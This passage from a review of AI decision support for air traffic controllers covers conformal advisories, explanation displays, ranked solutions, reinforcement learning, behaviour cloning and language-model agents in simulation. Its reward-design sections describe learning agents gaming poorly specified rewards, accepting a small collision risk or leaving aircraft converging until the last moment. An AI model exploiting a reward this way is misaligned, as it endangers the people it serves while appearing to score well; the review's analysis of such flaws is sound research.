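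Controllers may also be biased against machines. That would lower acceptance of both kinds of advisory, so comparing the two cannot reveal it. Controllers might also dislike advice from anyone.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated these explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* with 14 Swedish controllers, five of them experienced and nine just starting on-the-job training. Each controller solved the same right-angle conflict four times, with the repeats hidden among other scenarios. Whether a controller counted as consistent depended on how the researchers described the solution. Seven always sent the aircraft they moved first behind the other one, four always sent it in front, and three did each twice. But only three turned the same aircraft to the right all four times.

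The controllers' stated preferences for this conflict did not match what they did in the simulator. Seven of them always had A pass behind B, but when the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict, none chose that result and four chose the opposite. A developer who wants to copy a controller's style therefore has to record the controller's actual solutions and then work out which of their features are habits.

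To test for bias, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some advisories came from a colleague and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20, too many to reveal any difference between the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the "human" solutions as somewhat safer and closer to their own, although the two sets were identical. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The study offers slight evidence that the supposed source affected controllers' opinions of the advice. It offers no evidence that the source affected whether they accepted it, but five people are far too few to rule that out.

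The nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style (78%) and 12 of 18 others (67%). The difference was in the same direction as in MUFASA but was not statistically significant. Westin later analysed how controllers in both the Shannon and the Swedish trials had solved the repeated conflicts by hand. They were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to turn an aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but not in details such as the direction and size of the turn. On present evidence, this inconsistency explains the rejections at Shannon better than a dislike of machines does.

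### MAHALO's personal, group and optimal advice

A later SESAR project, MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation), tried to generate such advice with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, of whom they analysed data from 18 and 14 respectively. These controllers were much more experienced than the Shannon group, averaging 21 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden.

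Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, in six scenarios repeated six times. Several weeks later, the controllers supervised a simulated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever it detected a conflict. These proposals came from three kinds of model:

| Model | How the team built it |
|---|---|
| Personal | Researchers looked for patterns in the controller's repeated solutions and wrote advisories to match |
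| Group | A neural network learned from images of conflicts, each labelled with the aircraft a controller had turned and by how much |
| Optimal | A program learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with little deviation, without using any controller's solutions |

The team had planned to train a separate network for each controller but had too few examples for the networks to learn reliably. The group network learned from 720 solutions in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden, where the team added the Italian data. For the personal advisories, the team had only six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how far apart they left the pair.

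The main experiment used two of the original conflicts. In one the aircraft converged at an angle of 68 degrees, and in the other at 134 degrees. Controllers rated their agreement with each advisory:

| Trial and conflict | Separation the optimal advisory aimed for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 miles | Higher agreement with optimal than with personal or group advice |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 miles | No overall difference |
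| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 miles | Higher agreement with personal and optimal than with group advice |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 miles | Higher agreement with personal and group than with optimal advice |

Personal advice therefore did well in Sweden but not in Italy. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimal advice as more like their own solutions than the personal advice was, which suggests that the personal models did not capture how they worked. This is stronger evidence against these models than against conformance itself, which MUFASA had tested with genuine replays.

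The optimal advice also differed between countries because the team gave the program different options. In Italy, the program proposed small turns about 20 seconds into the scenario. In Sweden, it waited more than a minute and a half and left a much wider gap. The results therefore cannot show whether Italian and Swedish controllers differ in how much they value optimal advice.

### The separation margin

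Controllers tended to respond better to optimal advice if it aimed for roughly the separation they preferred. The team divided the controllers in each trial into two equal groups, according to how close their usual separation was to the advisory's. Controllers could modify an advisory before carrying it out. In the 134-degree conflict in Sweden, with the fullest explanation, the closer group typically changed the separation by 1 mile and the other group by 3.2 miles. In the same conflict in Italy, the figures were zero and 2.6 miles.

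Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four combinations of country and conflict allowed up to 84 comparisons between the groups. About four would reach the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. The researchers report 11 significant differences, one of which went against the pattern, with controllers farther from the advisory's margin agreeing with it more. The pattern is probably real, but no single comparison is strong evidence for it.

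It also makes practical sense. In the earlier example of A and B, a gap of 6.6 miles needs a turn of about 13 degrees and adds about 2 miles to the flight, while a gap of 10.7 miles needs about 22 degrees and adds nearly 5 miles. A controller used to tight margins will see the larger turn as wasteful, and a more cautious colleague may be uncomfortable with the smaller one.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, therefore recommend personalising target separation. This would be far easier than imitating a controller's whole style, since software could estimate one number from a modest set of past solutions, or the controller could set it. A minimum value would prevent anyone from choosing too small a margin. Cocchioni and colleagues also state that controllers are more likely to accept a personalised system, a stronger conclusion than MAHALO's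 mixed results support.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation might persuade a controller to accept a solution from the tool that differs from their own. MAHALO tested this with three displays. The first showed only the proposed heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The third included both, plus a short text describing the solution and the target separation.

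The displays made no overall difference to controllers' responses, though there was a trend towards less agreement with more explanation. Westin and colleagues think the extra detail made it easier for controllers to compare the advisory's margin with their own. Controllers whose preferences were close to the advisory stayed as positive or became more so, while the others generally became less positive.

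A fall in acceptance may mean that an explanation is working, because a good explanation should make people more willing to accept good advice and less willing to accept bad advice. Acceptance is a useful measure of an explanation only if the researchers know which advisories controllers should have accepted, and for many conflicts that is a matter of preference.

Explanations also take time to read. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, describes a test with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to join a control centre. The test was part of ARTIMATION, another SESAR project. An optimiser solved each conflict, and participants saw its answer in one of three forms. The plain version showed the new routes and the instructions to give. A heat map added green and red areas for the safe and conflicting paths the optimiser had explored.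 A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest moment to act.

All 11 experts preferred the plain version, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Six of the ten students also preferred it, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Participants rated the plain version easier to understand than the storyboard. The experts had used similar displays for years and had little training on the new ones, which may partly explain their preference. But participants had up to a minute to study each display and no other traffic to handle, so the more elaborate displays would probably do worse in a busy sector.

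Experts compared the advice with their own solution and assumed theirs was better unless the software could improve on it. Students were more open to the advice, and some began to doubt their own solutions when the two differed. Some experts objected that the optimiser moved as few aircraft as possible, whereas they would spread the changes so that no single flight was affected too much. No display could have resolved that disagreement, because these experts understood the optimiser's solution but preferred a different one.

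Hurter and colleagues recommend giving controllers detailed explanations in training and in reviews after a shift, but not when they must decide quickly. Controllers could learn how the software chooses in those sessions and see only its answer while working traffic. As a compromise, Cocchioni and colleagues suggest letting controllers call up an explanation when they want one.

### AWARE's explainable rules

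Software is easier to explain if it follows steps a person can inspect. AWARE, a SESAR project on human–machine collaboration, uses this approach. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's conflict tool, which looks 15 minutes ahead and follows a series of decisions modelled on those of expert controllers. The tool supports a larger AI assistant but uses no AI techniques itself.

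The tool reports conflicts and also "situations of interest", in which two aircraft will pass less than 10 miles apart without breaching the minimum. Controllers in the FAA trial by Willems and colleagues had wanted some information about near misses too. The tool also takes into account what each aircraft will be doing at the closest approach, and should not suggest a climb for one that will be descending by then. It stores the facts behind each solution so that the assistant can explain the choice.

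AWARE also allows for solutions going out of date while the controller considers them, which replays and fixed advisories do not. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers 4 miles in 30 seconds. The tool therefore tests each manoeuvre starting immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds. A solution counts as conflict-free only if all three versions are, and the tool recalculates after 30 seconds.

In advisory mode, the controller makes the decision and carries it out. In execution mode, the assistant carries out the manoeuvre after telling the controller, who initially has 30 seconds to respond. Responsibility stays with the controller in both modes. Pérez-Castán and colleagues say that further work must establish whether these arrangements are feasible in operation and acceptable to regulators.

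AWARE copies the methods of controllers in general rather than those of the individual using it. Its solutions should look familiar to most controllers but can still differ from what a particular controller wants.

### JARVIS and the ranking of safe options

Most of these aids offered a single solution, so a controller who disliked it had to change it or start again. JARVIS, a SESAR project led by Collins Aerospace, tested a tool that ranks several solutions by preference.

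The system uses two programs. TESLA (Tactical Encounter SoLver Assistant), which Airbus Defence and Space developed, predicts the aircraft's paths, detects conflicts and finds clearances that would resolve them. BULATSA, Bulgaria's air navigation service provider, worked with Airbus on the prototype. The second program, CORA (Conflict Resolution Advisory), ranks TESLA's solutions by what controllers are likely to prefer.

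In the example of A and B, TESLA might find that the controller could turn A behind B, turn both aircraft, or descend B by 1,000 feet. CORA would then rank these options by the controller's likely preference. If CORA predicts that preference wrongly, it ranks a good option too low, but every option has still passed TESLA's conflict check. A list takes longer to read than a single advisory, so the ranking has to be good enough that the controller usually accepts the first or second item.

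ENAC (2025) hosted the first full trial from 24 to 28 March 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, eight en-route controllers took part, each with more than ten years' experience. Software played the part of the pilots and neighbouring sectors. Over three days, the controllers worked under three conditions:

| Condition | What the controller had |
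|---|---|
| Baseline | TESLA alone, for conflict detection |
| Expert ranking | TESLA, with CORA ranking solutions by expert judgement |
| Learned ranking | TESLA, with CORA ranking solutions by a model trained on real controllers' decisions |

Comparing the learned ranking with the expert ranking shows whether learning from controllers adds anything to rules that specialists can write down, a question that MUFASA and MAHALO left open. Without this comparison, if controllers did better with the learned ranking than with TESLA alone, this might only mean that any suggestions help.

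Those rules may be hard to improve on. An earlier EUROCONTROL project, also called CORA (Conflict Resolution Assistant), was meant to give controllers a ranked list of solutions based on what groups of controllers had said they would do. According to Hurter and colleagues, its researchers studied controllers in seven countries and found that they generally agreed on the principles they used. The controllers also named 11 things they would never do, such as rely on speed changes to resolve a conflict. An engineer can put such options at the bottom of the list without training a model.

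The SESAR Joint Undertaking said after the March session that it was too early for even provisional results. ENAC planned a second session with more controllers in May 2025 and promised results by the end of that year. *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation*, published by the EU's research information service, CORDIS, gave mid-2026 as the target for showing that JARVIS's assistants improve aviation work. According to CORDIS, the goal for the controller assistant was technology readiness level 4, which means validation in a laboratory, so even a very good result would leave it well short of daily use.

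### What conformance costs

A tool that copies a controller can be no more efficient than that controller. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), a review of 16 papers, describes a compromise by Guleria and colleagues. Their software scores each possible solution for its similarity to the controller's usual choice and for its efficiency, then adds the two scores with adjustable weights. In an invented example, the controller's usual solution gets 1.0 for similarity and 0.3 for efficiency, the most efficient solution gets 0.2 and 1.0, and a third gets 0.8 for both. With equal weights, the third scores highest. In their test, controllers most liked the solutions closest to their own. They liked the balanced ones almost as much and the purely efficient ones less.

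That result suggests a tool could gain some efficiency with little loss of acceptance. It would still need a model of what each controller usually does, which takes a lot of data. Guleria and colleagues recorded more than 570 conflicts to model two controllers, and the models could predict only heading changes. Many controllers prefer to change an aircraft's level, so a practical version would need many more examples. A provider with hundreds of controllers would have to collect these from normal traffic, where no two conflicts are exactly alike.

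Personalisation may also suit some controllers better than others. The more experienced of Guleria's two controllers was very consistent and accepted the other's solutions only if they looked identical to their own. The less experienced one was more flexible and sometimes adopted the colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but if this holds more widely, conformance matters most to experienced controllers and could deprive newer ones of a chance to learn.

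Controllers also work in teams. The planner has to anticipate what the tactical controller will do, and a colleague taking over the sector has to understand solutions already under way, so training encourages controllers to work in similar ways. A tool that reinforced each person's habits would work against that training, and its advice might change abruptly when a new controller took over.

The most serious drawback of advice that resembles the controller's own is that the aid may repeat the controller's mistakes instead of catching them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller and an aid each overlook a dangerous third aircraft once in 100 cases. If their errors are independent, both will overlook it once in 10,000 cases. If the aid has learned from the controller and repeats half of the controller's oversights, both will overlook it once in 200. A separate conflict check, such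 as TESLA's in JARVIS, removes much of this danger, but it can't correct bad habits that involve no predicted conflict. For example, a controller might regularly leave aircraft on courses that are safe only if somebody remembers to turn them later, which is contrary to ensured separation.

Controllers may also check familiar advice less carefully. In MUFASA, they responded a second faster when shown their own solutions, which could mean that they understood the advice more quickly or that they checked it less. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because every advisory solved the conflict and the researchers had told the controllers so. A test would need to include unsafe advisories, some in the controller's own style and some in a colleague's, and compare how many of each the controllers caught. If they missed more of those in their own style, a higher acceptance rate would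 be a reason for concern about the tool.

Westin acknowledges that conformance can raise trust regardless of how well a system performs, and thinks it may matter mainly when a tool is new. Controllers may need to use a tool before they trust it but be unwilling to use it without that trust, so advice that resembles their own could help them start. Cocchioni and colleagues likewise advise against making imitation the main aim. They recommend that the software search for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where appropriate, and explain any advice that goes against those preferences.

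Westin and colleagues also suggest that a tool could begin with advice very close to the controller's own and gradually move towards more efficient solutions as trust grows. Controllers would have to know about this shift, because someone who has spent months approving familiar solutions at a glance could otherwise keep doing so after the solutions have changed.

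## Reinforcement learning and neural networks for conflict resolution

MAHALO's optimal advice came from a program trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Research groups have applied this method to conflict resolution since at least 2018, and their programs often keep well over 90% of simulated aircraft apart. But Carvell and colleagues point out that none of these programs has reached operational use.

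### States, actions and rewards

To use reinforcement learning, a designer turns conflict resolution into something like a computer game. The program, usually called an agent, receives a description of the traffic (the state) and picks an action, such as turning one aircraft 10 degrees left or doing nothing. A simulator then moves the traffic forward by a few seconds and returns a score (the reward). The agent's policy, which converts states into actions, is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions followed by high total rewards become more likely.

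The state has to include each aircraft's planned maneuvers as well as its position and speed. Two aircraft on parallel tracks look safe unless the state shows that one will turn at the next point on its route.

An untrained policy acts almost at random, so it needs a lot of practice. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to keep just two aircraft apart. This took more than 30 million six-second steps, or about 50,000 hours of simulated flying, which ran in around 60 hours on a modern server.

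Designers also choose how much weight to give future rewards. In that study, each reward counted for 1% less with every step of delay, so a loss of separation five minutes away mattered 61% as much as an immediate one. This discounting works like a look-ahead time with a gradual cutoff.

The reward is the hardest part to get right. A simple one would be

reward = −S × (losses of separation) − (extra miles flown) − N × (instructions given)

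where S and N are weights that the designer chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can handle a possible conflict in three ways:

| Behaviour | Chance of losing separation | Extra miles | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Many small turns | 0% | 2.5 | 12 |
| One clear turn, then a turn back | 0% | 4 | 2 |

The average reward for each behaviour depends on the weights:

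| Weights | Do nothing | Many small turns | One clear turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1,000, N = 0.1 | −20 | −3.7 | −4.2 |
| S = 1,000, N = 0.5 | −20 | −8.5 | −5.0 |
| S = 100, N = 0.5 | −2 | −8.5 | −5.0 |

With the top row's weights, training favours many small corrections, because they save a mile and a half and each instruction carries almost no penalty. Raising N to 0.5 makes the clear turn the best option. With the bottom row's weights, the agent learns to accept a 2% risk of losing separation, because avoiding that risk would lower its expected reward.

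*Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents* (Xue, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at NASA's Ames Research Center to steer an aircraft past five others. The model received a penalty of 1 for coming too close to another aircraft and small penalties for changing heading. When no single turn could prevent a loss of separation, it often didn't turn. The team therefore reduced the penalty for less severe losses of separation. For example, the penalty fell from 1 to 0.8 if the closest approach was half the minimum distance. This made turning away worthwhile even when one turn wasn't enough.

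### Brittain and Wei's autonomous controller

Carvell and colleagues single out Brittain and Wei's *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019) among the first of the recent attempts. Brittain and Wei, then at Iowa State University, saw full automation as the ultimate solution for dense traffic and were inspired by NASA's Autoresolver. But they wanted a network that could give an answer immediately, without testing one path after another.

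Each aircraft had its own agent, but all the agents used copies of a single network, which learned from all their experience. Each copy received its own aircraft's speed, acceleration, route, and distances to the intersection and the end of the route, along with the same information for the three nearest relevant aircraft. An aircraft on a crossing route was no longer relevant once it had reached the intersection, and training did not work well without this rule.

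A layer of 32 nodes condensed the information about the neighbours, and two layers of 256 nodes combined the result with the aircraft's own data. One output of the network, the actor, gave the probabilities of slowing to the minimum cruise speed, keeping the present speed, or accelerating to the maximum. The other, the critic, estimated the total reward still to come. If an action turned out better than the critic had estimated, training made it more likely. The training method, Proximal Policy Optimisation, also limited how far the policy could change in one update, so that a few lucky results could not destabilise it.

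The reward was −1 if another aircraft was within 3 nautical miles. At a distance d of 3 to 10 miles, it was −0.1 + 0.005d, which rises from −0.085 at 3 miles to −0.05 just inside 10. Both aircraft in a close pair received the penalty, which encouraged their agents to cooperate.

The experiments used BlueSky, an open-source simulator from TU Delft. One test sector had three routes with two intersections, and the other had two routes that merged. In each run, 30 aircraft entered at random intervals of 4, 5 or 6 minutes, and each agent chose a speed every 12 seconds. Training on the sector with intersections took 20,000 runs and less than four days.

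Brittain and Wei then tested each policy in 200 more runs. At the intersections, an average of 29.99 of the 30 aircraft left the sector without losing separation, which they reported as resolving 99.97% of conflicts. The average and standard deviation match what one loss of separation between two aircraft would produce in 200 runs. At the merging point, all 30 aircraft left the sector without losing separation in every run.

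This was a good result for a first attempt, but 99.97% is the share of aircraft that got through safely, including any that would never have been in conflict. Brittain and Wei did not report how many would have lost separation without control, so it is hard to judge how difficult the task was.

They also greatly simplified the task. Every aircraft was a Boeing 747-400 that could not leave its route, so the agents could only change speeds. Controllers in EUROCONTROL's CORA study had ruled out relying on speed changes, which work slowly. An aircraft that slows by 30 knots takes ten minutes to fall 5 miles behind where it would otherwise have been. The reward did not penalize instructions either. With ten aircraft in the sector, the agents could issue 50 speed changes a minute, far more than anyone could read out over a radio.

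Later work removed some of these limits. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020) added an attention network, which learns how much weight to give each of the other aircraft and can handle any number of them. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) lists a 2021 paper, from the same line of work, on making such agents safer. The group then developed a version for highly automated traffic corridors, including drone corridors. By 2026, Wei was at George Washington University, testing whether language models could talk like controllers.

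### Graph networks and multiple solutions

Looking only at the nearest aircraft can miss the most urgent conflict. Three aircraft 10 miles away may pose no conflict, while one 60 miles away and approaching head-on will lose separation in under three and a half minutes if both aircraft are flying at 480 knots. A graph network avoids this by treating every aircraft as a point and drawing lines between those that may affect each other. Each point sends information along its lines, so after two rounds an aircraft's agent can take account of its neighbours' neighbours. This helps when turning away from one aircraft would push another into a conflict.

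Dalmau and Allard used such a network in 2020 to change both speed and heading, and Vouros and colleagues later used one in their ResoLver system. In *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, Badea, Groot and colleagues added altitude control, which most earlier work had left out.

A conflict may also have several good solutions, which can be a problem for a policy that describes its choice with a single bell curve. If turning 30 degrees left and turning 30 degrees right are both safe, the policy may centre the curve between them and keep the aircraft flying straight into the conflict. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an action remains. Such a model can represent several separate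 options.

One reinforcement learning agent chose among 27 combinations of heading, speed and level changes, using information about the three nearest aircraft. Training began with light traffic and lenient safety rules, then gradually moved to denser traffic and stricter rules. In the densest simulated traffic, the agent succeeded 94.1% of the time and had about 59% fewer near mid-air collisions than the next best learning method. It still failed in about one case in 17, a rate that would be unacceptable for a human controller.

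### From small turns to one clear instruction

A controller can turn an aircraft 70 degrees with one instruction, but an agent that can only turn aircraft by 10 degrees needs seven. Allowing larger turns makes training harder, because a controller has well over 100 choices for each aircraft, including all the headings and levels. Carvell and colleagues developed action stacking, a method for getting sensible instructions from an agent with very few actions.

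They trained a policy to guide two aircraft along their routes. It could turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing, which makes five actions in all. The reward penalised distance d from the centre of the route, in nautical miles, by

r = exp(−(d/6)²) − 1

The penalty is 0.1 at 2 miles from the centre of the airway and 0.94 at 10 miles, the airway's edge. When instructions carried no penalty, the policy constantly turned the aircraft left and right to stay near the centre.

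The researchers then added a penalty that starts at 1 when the agent gives an instruction and falls by 0.1 with each six-second step, reaching zero after a minute. A new instruction resets it to 1. Before weighting, the penalties for seven turns given a minute apart total 38.5, while those for seven turns given in consecutive steps total 11.5. The policy therefore learned to leave the aircraft alone most of the time and give its instructions in bursts.

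Action stacking combines each burst of instructions into one without retraining the network. When the policy outputs a 10-degree right turn, the software stops the simulated clock, updates the aircraft's assigned heading and runs the policy again. If the policy outputs that turn seven times in a row and then no instruction, the software issues "turn right 70 degrees".

| Policy for guiding two aircraft | Average instructions in a 30-minute run |
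|---|---|
| No penalty for instructions | 113.0 |
| Penalty for instructions | 14.5 |
| Penalty and action stacking | 7.2 |
| Trained with 37 actions, including large turns | 6.3 |

Stacking came close to the policy with 37 actions, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate test with changes of level, the software combined 15 small climb instructions into one.

These policies did not have to keep the aircraft apart. Carvell and colleagues next added a penalty based on how close the aircraft would come if they received no further instructions. This is much nearer to ensured separation than Brittain and Wei's reward, which gave agents no penalty until another aircraft was within 10 miles. With the new penalty, two aircraft 60 miles apart incur a penalty of 0.6 if they are on course to collide, but only about 0.01 if they will pass 10 miles apart.

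In 100 test runs, the stacked policy lost separation once and the 37-action policy nine times. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the test traffic, but the test compared only one trained policy of each kind. The stacked policy gave an average of 81 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds, for just two aircraft. That was fewer than the 37-action policy's 126, but at about 40 per aircraft it still exceeded the researchers' target of under 30. In one illustrated run the policy gave only seven instructions, so it could sometimes work like a controller, but not reliably.

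### Learning from controllers' choices

Another way to get familiar-looking instructions is to train a network on controllers' past clearances. Each training example pairs a traffic situation with the clearance the controller gave, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match. This is supervised learning, or behaviour cloning when the aim is to imitate a person. It needs no reward, so designers don't have to decide how much to penalise an extra instruction.

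Much of this work comes from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where Guleria (2024) combined it with research on advice that suits individual controllers in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution*. Aoulad hadj, Mansouri and Qbadou report in *AI-Based Conflict Detection and Decision Support in Air Traffic Control* that controllers accepted more than 70% of the advice from Guleria's system. MUFASA's controllers accepted replays of their own solutions about as often, so there may be little room for improvement, though the two trials were very different. Bastas and Vouros built a network that predicts whether a controller will intervene and which manoeuvre they will choose. These predictions could help an aid withhold advice on conflicts the controller would rather watch for a while.

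A network that imitates controllers can compound its errors, which its accuracy on single decisions doesn't show. If it matches the controller 95% of the time, it has only a 60% chance of matching ten decisions in a row. After a poor decision, the traffic may look unlike anything in the recordings, because a good controller would have prevented that situation, and the network becomes more likely to err again. This matters less for an aid that offers one suggestion at a time than for an agent that runs the sector.

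Recordings also leave out the controller's reasons. The controller may have turned an aircraft to resolve a conflict, avoid a storm or grant a pilot's request, and a network that cannot distinguish these cases will learn to turn aircraft for no visible reason.

### Language models that choose clearances

Large language models have general knowledge of aviation from their training text. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024) of TU Delft gave such models direct control of traffic in BlueSky. Their agent can call functions to list the aircraft, calculate when each pair will be closest and send commands. In one case with three converging aircraft, it turned one to a heading of 225 degrees, checked the traffic again and instructed another to descend 2,000 feet.

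The agent could also consult a library of its past cases. After each case, the software marked the commands that had removed a conflict as worth repeating and the rest as mistakes, and the model added its reasons. The best version solved all but one of 120 conflicts, with up to four aircraft at a time. It could explain its decisions in plain English, but the explanations may not reflect how the model reached them.

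Some of the agent's successes came by trial and error. In one example, it turned an aircraft 30 degrees, found that the conflict remained, and then told the other aircraft to descend. A pilot would have flown the useless turn while the two aircraft got closer. Testing the turn with a conflict probe first would have avoided this. Xue and colleagues also note that the study gives little information about how far the aircraft flew.

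Their own agent used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and received the positions and speeds of nearby aircraft as text. Training it in the simulator raised the success rate from a baseline of 65.9% to as much as 96.1%. It could choose among only five turns, all at one altitude, and relied on other software to detect conflicts. The team proposes such agents as stand-ins for controllers in simulations and training, not as replacements for certified controllers.

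A language model may learn more from human examples than from a reward. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) reports on models that keep small drones apart in BlueSky. Before fine-tuning, the model had many near collisions. Training it on human-labelled decisions gave the best overall results. A form of reinforcement learning came second, although in one dense scenario it was best at preventing near collisions between two model-controlled drones. Drones and airliners have different separation rules, so these results do not show which method would work better in an en-route sector.

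A controller also has to keep track of a long conversation. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each played the controller in 36 exchanges from a real light-aircraft flight over San Francisco Bay, answering the pilot's recorded words. The models reliably sounded like controllers but often got the content wrong. One model, which had started acknowledging everything, answered "Roger" when it should have ended the radar service and given the pilot the next airport's frequency.

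Mistakes built up because each model read its own earlier replies. When the researchers replaced those replies with what the real controller had said, performance recovered. Adding more rules to the prompt tended to worsen performance, while adding a full example from another flight improved it. The test did not involve conflict resolution, and newer models may do better, but it shows how an agent that gives good individual answers can still lose track of the situation over a whole shift.

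### Comparing methods on the same traffic

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. A review by Aoulad hadj and colleagues lists 25–30% for deep reinforcement learning and 70–90% for behaviour cloning in a table column for average accuracy or success. But the lower figure is a reduction in conflicts, and the higher one includes controllers' acceptance of advice. They also report that a reinforcement learning program by Sui and colleagues solved 80% of conflicts.

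*BlueSky-Gym* (Groot, Leto and colleagues, 2024) provides seven open-source tasks, based on BlueSky, as a common test for researchers. The tasks include descending past cruising traffic, crossing a busy sector and merging with other arrivals. The software generates new traffic for every run, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of actions.

Groot and colleagues trained four standard algorithms for two million steps on each task, and none was best overall. Proximal Policy Optimisation, which Brittain and Wei used, as did Carvell and colleagues, often did worse than the others, though it might have caught up with more training. Two of the other algorithms learned nothing on the merging task, and nobody yet knows why. In the first release, the agent controls only one aircraft while the rest follow fixed rules, so the agent's job is closer to a pilot's than a controller's.

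Comparisons with older methods are scarcer. Li and colleagues write that learned policies have done better than traditional rules in standard crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters. However, their main comparison is with other learning methods, and Xue and colleagues measured improvement over a baseline model. A fair test would give a learned policy, an optimiser and a set of rules the same traffic, wind and limit on instructions. The trainee controller's exam that Carvell and colleagues adapted for software provides a shared test, but the two agents they tested, Hawk and Falcon, use rules and optimisation. No one has yet published a result on it for a reinforcement learning agent.

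### Why good simulated results have not led to use

Carvell and colleagues attribute much of the slow progress to researchers simplifying the task to suit their technology. Many agents work at a single flight level, although a controller also has to climb aircraft to their cruising levels and bring them down again. Others handle one pair of aircraft and ignore the rest of the sector. Even some more complete versions of the task penalise only a loss of separation, so an agent can score well by leaving aircraft on a collision course and turning them at the last moment, which violates the principle of ensured separation.

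Most agents also assume that aircraft respond immediately. *Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction* (Chen, Ren and colleagues) points out that a controller has to read the advice, decide, and then speak to the pilot, one at a time. AWARE's conflict tool allows for this delay, but an agent trained with instant, perfect responses has never had to leave a margin for it.

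Rare events are a problem in training as well as in testing. If an aircraft has an emergency in one run out of 10,000, an agent that trains on 20,000 runs will encounter about two emergencies and may never learn how to respond. Testers can add more emergencies, but only of the kinds they anticipate.

Even Brittain and Wei's 99.97% result would not be safe enough for real traffic. One loss of separation in 200 runs of 30 aircraft is one per 6,000 flights. At that rate, Europe's summer traffic of about 36,000 flights a day would have about six losses of separation a day if each flight crossed only one sector. This is not a forecast, because the simulated sector wasn't typical.

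Engineers also cannot make up for limited testing by reading the policy. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes learned policies as opaque and hard to verify. If a provider changed a route, it might also have to retrain the network and test everything again.

### Safety shields and tougher training

A safety shield is a separate program that checks each of the network's actions before it reaches the aircraft, in case the network is wrong. If an action fails the check, the shield blocks it and uses the network's next choice or a simple fallback, such as stopping a climb. Engineers then have to verify the shield and its fallbacks, which is much easier than verifying the network. NASA's TSAFE was meant to protect the Autoresolver in a similar way.

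The strictest shields use formal methods to prove that a system stays safe under stated assumptions. One approach, which Tomlin and colleagues applied to aircraft conflicts, calculates every position an aircraft could reach. Suppose a manoeuvre is predicted to leave two aircraft 6.5 miles apart in five minutes, but the speed of each is uncertain by 10 knots. Each could be 0.8 miles from its predicted position, so in the worst case they would be 4.8 miles apart. The shield would reject the manoeuvre because this is below the 5-mile minimum, but it would accept a predicted gap of 7 miles. For a conflict 20 minutes away, the predicted gap would have to be at least 11.7 miles, and in a busy sector no manoeuvre may achieve that.

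The proof also holds only while its assumptions are true. If a pilot turns the wrong way or the wind is stronger than the stated limit, the aircraft may leave the calculated area. A shield that checks only the next few minutes can also allow a series of individually safe actions that leaves the aircraft with no safe manoeuvre.

Simulating each manoeuvre several times under different conditions is a check that needs less computation. Kent and colleagues use it with a rule-based agent, Mallard, and simulate changes in wind, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. The same check could be applied to a learned policy. It proves nothing about conditions that aren't simulated, but it rejects fewer useful manoeuvres than a worst-case calculation would.

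Training can include uncertainty too. If the simulator varies the wind, the rate of climb and the pilot's response time from run to run, a policy that leaves too little separation between aircraft will lose reward and learn to leave more. Designers can also make emergencies far more common in training than in real life, though the agent may then become too cautious in ordinary traffic.

Chen and colleagues build the margin into an optimiser instead. They divide the airspace into a grid and count how many squares the second turning point could move in any direction without causing a conflict. The software then minimises the delay minus a weight times this count. Suppose one solution delays a flight by 20 seconds and has a margin of one square, while another delays it by 35 seconds and has a margin of four. The software picks the first with a weight of 2 and the second with a weight of 10.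 The method has so far worked in fast-time simulations, where reaction times come from a model and no controller judges whether a wider margin is worth the extra delay.

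## AI agents sit a trainee controller's exam: Project Bluebird

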